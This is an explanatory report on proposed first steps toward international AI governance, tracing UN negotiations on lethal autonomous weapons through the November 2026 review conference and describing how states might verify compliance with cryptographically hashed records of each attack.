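# First Steps Toward International Governance of Advanced AI: Autonomous Weapons Rules, Monitoring and Verification

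## What is proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

International governance of advanced AI means rules that states make together for the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, including systems that would outperform humans at most tasks. Several researchers and campaigners have suggested that states prepare for such rules in stages, and their combined suggestions form a sequence of three steps. States would first practise by making rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They would then agree that AI development should be monitored internationally. Finally, they would negotiate checks that inspectors can carry out without learning trade or state secrets.

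### Why states that want restraint may still race

The sequence addresses a problem of trust. Suppose two states both fear what a rushed AI programme might do, and each would most prefer that both hold back. The table shows both states' scores for each outcome, with State A's first. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
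| **State A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by matching B, since it gets 4 rather than 3 by holding back when B does, and 2 rather than 0 by racing when B does. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60% will therefore race, although it would prefer that neither did.

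Checks make betrayal less harmful to the betrayed state and less rewarding for the betrayer. If each state has an even chance of catching a secret programme early enough to start its own, half of all betrayals end with both states racing. The betrayed state then averages 1 instead of 0, and the betrayer averages 2.5 instead of 3. As a result, the confidence A needs before it will hold back drops from 67% to 40%.

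This reasoning assumes that each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. A government that valued winning alone at 5 would race whatever it believed about its rival, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance would not change its choice, but detection could. If the rival catches cheating in time with probability *d*, cheating against a restrained rival is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which falls below 4, the value of mutual restraint, once *d* exceeds one third.

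*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, listed conditions that make cooperation on AI more likely, several of which correspond to entries in the table. Quick and public verification raises the odds of detection. A long "breakout time", the interval between a state's decision to cheat and its decisive advantage, makes betrayal less harmful to the victim. Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other fields on both conditions, as well as on the temptation to defect and on agreement about what counts as compliance. But he thought governments might come to see unrestricted racing as a risk to human survival, which would favor cooperation, and he hoped technical inventions would make verification easier.

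### What each step should supply to the next

Negotiating rules for autonomous weapons is supposed to give states experience they can use in governing AI more broadly. The subject is narrower than AI as a whole, but diplomats and officers from rival states would still have to define an AI-enabled technology, agree on what to prohibit and abide by the result. There is some historical evidence that one agreement helps the next. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, found in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that successful rules often build on earlier rules for similar weapons. For example, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible.

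An agreement in principle on monitoring would provide a mandate to design an inspection system. Governments have little reason to pay engineers and lawyers for that work while they still dispute whether to allow inspections at all.

Negotiation over secrets comes last because it applies a general promise of openness to particular laboratories and data centres. CNAS describes this as a difficulty throughout arms control, because the openness that would calm a rival's fears can also show that rival where one's own forces are weak. Inspecting AI could expose commercial secrets as well as military ones, since private companies hold much of what an inspector would want to see. If the negotiators succeed, each state will have a way to learn in time what the other is doing, which the two states in the table lacked.

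### Who has proposed it

No single writer discussed below sets out all three steps in order. The case for starting with autonomous weapons comes from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty on them. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he called their governance a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He pointed out that bodies already working on AI rules, such as the OECD, leave military questions aside so that their members can agree more easily. His essay covers only that first step and has no plan for monitoring AI development.

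According to Dafoe, international cooperation often begins with norms, meaning a rough shared understanding of which actions are unacceptable. It then moves on to weak treaties between two states or within a region, and institutions later consolidate that cooperation. He distinguishes institutions by their strength. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would also rule on breaches and authorise sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does, and the strongest would itself control the dangerous technology. He gives autonomous weapons no special place in this sequence.

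*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, also discusses a staged approach. It is a model treaty banning artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. In their first note, the drafters accept that states may prefer smaller steps that let AI research continue but keep the option of stopping it later. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of control. They add that the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a halt, is working on proposals for governments that choose the slower route. MIRI's fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an appendix on a staged version that builds slowly from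 present conditions to the complete agreement.

Two workshop reports from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that holds yearly meetings on AGI strategy, come close to the sequence without stating it. In the 2018 white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues advised early cooperation on concrete, lower-stakes issues to create precedents and infrastructure for later. They did not choose autonomous weapons as the issue. Their example of a manageable topic for talks with China was zones for self-driving cars, and they cited the campaign against "killer robots" as a model for keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals. They were also doubtful about monitoring, because satellites can pick out nuclear sites but dangerous AI work is hard to tell from civilian work, and they questioned whether anyone could reliably watch every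 developer.

The report of the 2019 meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, repeats the advice about lower stakes. It also includes Aguirre's summary of more than two dozen project ideas, all meant to prepare for the arrival of general AI. The three most developed were an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, with FLI in the lead, a forecasting platform, and a legal instrument by which AI companies would commit to sharing very large profits. Aguirre did not make any of the three a condition for another.

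Some writers would not start with weapons rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of monitoring from the outset. If the major powers started tracking the location of all AI chips now, a secret data centre would become much less likely. On that view, chips could go missing during the years spent on weapons first. A deeper objection comes from *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. It argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes new models, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. If that is right, practice in arms control would prepare diplomats for the wrong task.

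### The basic vocabulary

*Arms control* means agreements between states to limit the development, possession or use of a weapon. One example is the ban on lasers that permanently blind soldiers, which CNAS counts among the most successful.

An imaginary treaty that allows each side 100 missile launchers can illustrate three further terms. *Monitoring* is collecting information about an activity that the agreement covers, for instance by photographing launch sites from a satellite. *Verification* is using monitoring and other evidence to judge whether a party keeps the agreement. Here, analysts would count the launchers in the photographs, compare the total with the number the other side declared, and decide whether they believe the declaration. *Compliance* is keeping the agreement, whether or not anyone checks. A state with 100 declared launchers and 20 more hidden in a tunnel does not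 comply, even if its declaration convinces the analysts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Such mechanisms seldom provide proof. The paper assumes that the party being checked is a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. What happens after a violation is detected is a separate matter, called *enforcement*.

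Formal verification has been rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than 50 years. It finds only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned.

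The remaining terms come from AI. *Compute* is the computation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI, can perform about 990 trillion FLOP a second in a common number format, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day at full speed.

A *training run* is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's weights. A thousand H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a 30-day run at their full rated speed, though chips are slower in practice. That total is above the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft agreement in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would prohibit training altogether. Retraining a finished chatbot on medical texts also counts as a training run, but typing instructions to the chatbot does not, because that leaves the weights unchanged.

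*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that, with the code, make up a model. An employee who copies a chatbot's weights onto a drive can take the chatbot without removing it from the company, so a treaty limiting how many models a state may hold would mean very little. This is one reason the choice among types of arms control matters.

### Bans, limits and rules on use

CNAS sorts arms control agreements by the stage of a weapon's life cycle at which they apply. Non-proliferation agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, apply earliest and are meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans on possession, such as the landmine and cluster munition treaties, do not restrict the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon.

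Limits on numbers let states keep a weapon but cap how many they can have. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union could each deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Rules on use restrict only what soldiers do with a weapon in war. Many states have renounced the use of expanding bullets in battle under a declaration made at The Hague in 1899, but police forces regularly use them.

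How to check compliance depends on the type of rule. Under a ban on possession, finding one hidden stockpile is enough to prove a violation. A limit on numbers requires a count that both sides trust. A rule on use is the hardest to check in advance, because the same object is lawful or unlawful depending on how someone uses it, and the evidence may be on a battlefield.

A single agreement can combine these types. Aguirre would prohibit small, cheap autonomous weapons aimed at people and set rules for the tracking, spread and human control of the permitted kinds. If Anyone Builds It proposes a treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence and, as a form of non-proliferation, bar states outside the treaty from owning large numbers of AI chips.

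Whether to make an agreement legally binding is a separate choice. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in the *Texas National Security Review*, point to many successful arrangements that were not legally binding, and to some that rested on tacit cooperation without a formal agreement. They also say arms control is the exception when nations compete over weapons.

The subject is pressing in late 2026 because such agreements have taken many years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was 13 years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Three steps taken one after another, at nine years each, would last into the 2050s. Meanwhile, developers keep training more capable models, and the number of chips inspectors would have to find keeps growing.

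## Negotiating an international rule on autonomous weapons

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. States attach separate protocols to the convention for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but no protocol covers autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the members gave themselves two more years to produce an "instrument" and left open whether it will be legally binding. They have a working definition of autonomous weapons, but they still disagree about what to forbid, how much control a human must keep, and whether Geneva is the right place to settle those two questions.

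### Which weapons the rule would cover

A definition determines which governments have to give something up, so delegations fight over single words. Three kinds of weapon show why.

The first is a warship's anti-missile gun. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, its radar detects incoming missiles, its computer ranks them and the gun fires. It is automated because a missile skimming the waves leaves only seconds to react. The second is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Some models send video to an operator who picks the target, while others dive at any radar whose signal matches one on a stored list. The third is a small drone whose pilot has picked out a tank on a screen. When jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre, onboard software tracks the tank and steers the drone into it.

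The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is open to all member states, worked for two and a half years on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand or if it only damages objects. The definition therefore covers the radar-hunting munition and the gun, whose crew specified the type of target but not the particular missile. It excludes a munition that can strike only what its operator picks. On the most natural reading, it also excludes the drone, because the pilot identified and selected the target and the software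 only engaged it.

Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was designed for, or on its primary function. Manufacturers could then have avoided the rule by selling a munition as operator-guided and including a fully automatic mode as a backup. According to a United Nations transcript of a session shortly before the group adopted its final report, In den Bosch said for the record that the group had considered such proposals and had not taken them up. He said that what matters is what a system can do. Under that test, the munition is covered even if the army that buys it never uses the automatic mode. The drawback is that the definition is broad, so it covers the ship's gun even on days when the crew fires it by hand.

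He also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase in the final wording, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have spotted. A weapon that makes its own choice within a category, such as "any tank in this valley", still falls under the definition. His explanation implies that the drone stays outside the definition as long as it can only pursue the tank its pilot chose. If the software can lose that tank and lock on to a similar one, the drone can select targets and falls under the definition. The two versions may look identical from the outside, which makes compliance hard to check.

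The definition also affects the dispute over whether autonomous weapons are already in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that experts quoted by the German news agency DPA see no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in the field. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points to media reports of early use in Ukraine, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026). Hehir and the experts are referring to machines that search for targets on a battlefield. Under the capability test, the automatic guns that navies first fitted decades ago also count as autonomous weapons, and not all such weapons need AI.

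### A full ban, a partial ban or two tiers

A ban on every weapon that meets the definition would be the simplest rule to write, but few governments with a navy would sign it, because their navies would have to remove guns that protect crews from missiles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting people in war, would ban a smaller class of these weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to forbid developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor has to recognise that from a gesture or a posture. The paper adds that police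 might adopt such weapons once armies had developed them, and that armed groups or criminals could acquire or modify them. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) gives an example of misuse, a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater.

For autonomous weapons that attack objects, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets temporarily because of how people use them. A civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between would not detect the change.

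Most governments that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC's proposals fit this approach, since they would ban targeting people and limit the targeting of objects. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants two tiers, but would prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control as well as those that target people. The table applies three possible rules to the weapons described above, using the capability definition.

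| Weapon | Full ban | Ban on targeting people only | Two tiers, with the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed within limits |
| Munition that hunts military radars | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed within limits |
| Drone that can only follow the tank its pilot chose | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drone that picks out people by their shape | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

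The December 2025 draft had two tiers. It included a version of one of the ICRC's two proposals, a call for states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects, but it did not ban weapons that target people. Its upper tier prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also prohibited making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. But international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and an upper tier that prohibits only what is already unlawful adds no new restrictions. The ICRC made this complaint in August 2026 about a later draft, which had also dropped the limit to military objects. It asked for both of its proposals to be included so that the text would "not merely restate" existing law.

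Restating the law could still have some value. Austria argues that without a common text each government will interpret the existing rules in its own way. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. India warned against stigmatising a new technology and hindering legitimate research. Neither objection depends on where the line between the tiers falls, so better drafting would not satisfy either government.

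### How much human control

Every delegation that spoke on the matter accepts some role for humans. Even Russia calls human control an important element in obeying the law of war. The delegations disagree about how demanding the standard should be and who decides whether a state has met it.

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". They generally mean that a person understands what the weapon will do in the circumstances, has time to think and can stop it. The experts' draft used a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the standard vary with the situation. For example, a gun on a warship alone on the open sea could operate with less human control than a drone over a city. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom among the supporters of the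 softer phrase, although Austria and Belgium would have liked the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia called it subjective and without any basis in international law, and the United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war.

A US Defense Department directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This wording omits "control", and a commander can exercise judgment once, at launch.

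Suppose an officer sends ten radar-hunting munitions over a strip of land 20 kilometres long for two hours. On the American formula, a well-informed decision to launch might be enough. On the Russian view, each state chooses the form its control takes, so Russia would decide for itself whether its officer had kept enough control. The measures listed in the December draft go further. The officer would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The munitions would need a way to shut down or destroy themselves, and could not significantly change the terms of their mission without a human. On a strict reading of "meaningful", control would also depend on whether the officer could foresee which radars would still be in that strip in the second hour, which is harder to determine.

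The group settled on "control and human judgment", so the word "human" no longer comes before "control". Greece preferred the earlier wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its view that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control at every phase. The December draft had not required such control either, since a commander could set most of its limits before launch.

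### Where to negotiate

The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, which in practice gives each of its 128 members a veto. Its defenders value it because its members include the United States, Russia, China and India. A rule that these states accept would cover many of the weapons that matter. South Africa wants a treaty, but at the September meeting it cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, arguing that only a forum that includes all sides can produce terms they will all keep. South Korea warned that competing forums would produce competing norms.

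Negotiating under a veto has worked poorly in the CCW. The CCW last banned a weapon in 1995, when it prohibited blinding lasers. Its 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions deals mainly with clearing them up after a war. Russia calls the CCW the best possible platform, which is understandable because it opposes new rules and can block them there.

Article 8 of the convention offers a way around part of the problem. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that a majority of members, currently 65, can convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Panama raised this option in September. But it may only postpone the veto, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus.

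No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. Austria and 20 other states sponsored the next one, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and 156 states voted for it. In October 2026 a further resolution won 163 votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the ICRC reads it as a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations and adopt the result by vote. It did so for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. A majority can produce a treaty this way, but it cannot make the states that matter most sign. The Assembly also gave the mandate for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

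Willing states can also negotiate a treaty outside the United Nations. Governments frustrated with the CCW did this for anti-personnel mines, in the Ottawa Convention of 1997, and again for cluster munitions. The United Nations' *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006) names Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden as asking a CCW review conference for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. They did not get it, and a group of states concluded a ban outside the CCW two years later. Four of those six were also among the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026, so they are familiar with this route.

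Supporters of this route argue that a treaty also changes the behaviour of states that don't join it. The United States never ratified the Ottawa Convention, but over time it stopped deploying anti-personnel mines and reduced its stockpile. However, ThePrint noted in March 2026 that several European states had recently withdrawn from the convention because they fear Russia. This suggests that states find a ban harder to keep when war seems close and some of their neighbours never joined. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to give up than mines. Armies could replace mines with other weapons, whereas the states investing most in autonomy expect it to decide future battles.

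### Twelve years of expert talks

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. By 2019 the group had 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons.

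The next review conference, in December 2021, was the first serious chance to begin treaty negotiations, but it failed to start them. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* attributed the failure to resistance from Russia, the United States and others. Members agreed only to recognise the 2019 principles and send the matter back to the experts. The United States said at the time that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires, and its position is much the same five years later. Stop Killer Robots called the forum a dead end and suggested that willing states go ahead on their own.

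The talks stayed in Geneva. In 2023 the CCW gave the group a new task: to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). This let delegates draft treaty-like text without committing to a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and support for negotiations grew. More than 40 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, signed a joint paper in November 2025. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number backing negotiations on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch said in March that the deadline would realistically be missed.

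The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed elements contain the capability definition, a statement that international humanitarian law applies in full, prohibitions on weapons that cannot comply with it, the passage on control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. In den Bosch called this a "monumental result". The United States particularly praised the definition, which it said had "long eluded" the group.

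To reach consensus, negotiators removed provisions from the text. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, drawing on *The Washington Post*, reports the deletions listed by Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks. Negotiators cut references to the design and development of the weapons, along with requirements that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those requirements had been in the draft the ICRC praised in August. The scope narrowed from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law and hence much of what police might do. *The Washington Post* named the United States and Russia as the governments that pressed for the changes. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

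France said the experts still had to work out legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's power to change its own mission, the details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. Türkiye, one of the 128 states that had agreed on the text, entered a broader reservation. It understood every "must" in the text as referring to duties states already had, and it held that the group's work should not become a basis for a binding instrument.

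### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left the decision on next steps to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. These conferences are held about every five years, so supporters of a treaty treated this one as the best opportunity they would have for some time.

States and the conference chair put forward several plans. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that the Irish-led group wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Seven countries, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, formally proposed launching negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The conference chair proposed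 two years to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The United States offered a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating first and deciding later whether the result would be legally binding.

France and Germany supported the October call for a strict mandate, but Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account based on *The Guardian*, lists them among the powers that opposed a binding law. Their joint proposal with Britain probably explains the discrepancy. They wanted negotiations to begin and, to get them, were prepared to leave open whether the rules would be legally binding.

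India had said in September that it would support a mandate that allowed enough time for further structured deliberation, and it wanted states to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. China had asked only for a mandate acceptable to all. Antena 3 reported that China and Iran were among the states that said during the conference that they supported a new protocol or were open to one. If that is right, the great powers were not united in opposing a protocol.

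Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, and the chair had to adjourn. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the rest of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, which may affect his judgements, but his account of how the wording changed is specific.

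Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood. During the night the majority made repeated concessions in the hope of bringing in Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". That wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by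 half past three.

The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group of experts has two years to do so. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and that a binding protocol is one possibility.

Opinions of this outcome differ sharply. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument is still possible. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thorneycroft, pointed out that the CCW had never before agreed to begin drawing up an instrument on these weapons. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Løvold considers the process non-committal and believes that states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere.

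Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes beyond that of 2023, which called only for elements. But the larger obstacle remains that any member, including Russia, can object to each clause as the experts draft it, to the recommendation on legal status, and to the adoption of a protocol in 2028. Even if adopted, a protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states had consented to it, so one adopted in late 2028 could not bind any state before the middle of 2029.

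Diplomats quoted by *The Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and bad faith, but said that the American delegates, the other main opponents, had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The American offer of five years and no binding result suggests that the two countries differed partly in manner. The difference may still matter to a negotiator, because a government that helps to write a voluntary text can later agree to make parts of it binding. The United States has at least stated the terms on which it would take part, while Russia's delegates reportedly said that they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

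### The leaders' understandings

On 19 November 2026, the fourth day of the conference, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions. No written text was released. Antena 3, citing *The Guardian*, reported that the United States told the Geneva conference that the two presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings that week. That is a weaker claim than saying they had agreed on it, and the United States remained hesitant about a binding treaty after the meetings.

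An earlier understanding was narrower and clearer. After Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House stated that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was not a treaty, and it provided no way to check compliance. But its scope is clear, because a decision to use nuclear weapons is a single, rare act reserved for a handful of people at the top of a state. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so the promise required little of them.

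An understanding about military decisions in general would reach much further, into choices that junior officers and their equipment make thousands of times a day in a war. Without a text, nobody can say which of those choices it covers or what counts as human involvement. A sailor switches on the anti-missile gun, an officer launches the radar-hunting munition and a pilot picks out the tank. A loose reading would count a human as involved in all three attacks and require no change from the United States or China, while a strict reading would put both the gun and the munition in breach. The experts in Geneva spent three years on that distinction and produced at least a paragraph on it, which the two countries could adopt without Russia's agreement.

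## Checking that an autonomous weapons rule is kept

An inspector can measure and photograph an armed drone and count its missiles without learning whether a person or a computer will choose its targets, because the same aircraft can often work either way. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered weapons that already find, track and rank targets and wait only for a person's signal to attack. They wrote that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in its software.

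Armies would consider it far too intrusive to let inspectors read their weapons' software, and an army that did allow it could load a different version as soon as the inspectors had left.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and missile mounts under the wings are visible. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. Any rule that states might accept will therefore allow remotely piloted drones while restricting autonomous ones that look identical.

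Secret development of an autonomous weapon may be easier to spot than the finished weapon. Gubrud and Altmann expected the most powerful autonomous weapons to need large test programmes, which are hard to hide. That is plausible for a swarm meant to sink warships, but less so for simple weapons. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

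### Secure records of each attack

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. Turkey's head of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish weapons were capable of it. Altmann and Suter, in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, still found it unclear whether a person had controlled the attacks, a question that a trustworthy record might have settled.

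Altmann, a German physicist, and his American colleague Mark Gubrud have proposed such records since 2013. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) argues that inspectors could check whether an accountable person controlled each attack, instead of trying to prove that a drone lacks an autonomous mode, which he concedes may be impractical.

Under their scheme, the control station records the video and other data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to fire. The drone separately records the launch and its time. The state keeps both recordings, so nobody else sees them during the fighting.

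The equipment computes a *cryptographic hash* of each recording to expose any later alteration. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, even for the whole Book of Genesis, an example used in *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021). The same input always gives the same code, but the slightest change gives a completely different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to reconstruct a file from its SHA-256 code or to make a second file with the same code. An outsider could still guess a very short file by hashing likely candidates and comparing the codes. A record containing only a time and the word "fire" would therefore not stay secret, but a minute of video has far too much detail to guess.

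Devices called glass boxes store each code with the time. Their hardware and software are open, so every party knows what they do. An international organisation set up by the treaty would collect the codes at periodic inspections or over a secure link. Altmann says that anyone who stole this database would gain no useful intelligence, although the time stamps might show how often a unit had attacked. The organisation could ask for the original recording of an attack months later, though probably not much more than a year later. It would choose attacks at random or because someone had raised doubts.

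Suppose State A's pilot, in a cabin far from the front, uses a drone to attack a fuel truck on 3 March. The commander approves the target, and the pilot presses the trigger at 14:06:31. The cabin's glass box stores a hash of the recording with that time and radios both to the drone. The drone's glass box stores them too, and logs a missile launch at 14:06:32. In April, inspectors visit the base and copy the hashes from both boxes.

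In September State B claims that the drone chose the truck by itself. The organisation requests the recording, State A hands it over, and the inspectors run it through the hash function. The result matches the code they copied in April, so State A has not changed the recording since the glass box hashed it. The times show that the command came before the launch, and the cabin's code in the drone's box shows that the cabin and the drone were in contact. If the drone had fired on its own, its box should show a launch with no earlier command from the cabin.

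### What the records cannot prove

A hash shows that a recording has not changed, but not that it was genuine in the first place. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. They would make forgery harder by combining several streams of data and by requiring the operator and commander to carry physical keys without which the weapon would not work. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to systematically study possible cheating.

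Inspectors must also be able to trust the glass boxes themselves. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), proving that nobody has tampered with inspection equipment remains an open problem in arms control. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, inspectors confirmed that neutron detectors responded to a test source but did little to check the software inside. Glass boxes would be more complicated than neutron detectors, and the army being monitored would have them most of the time.

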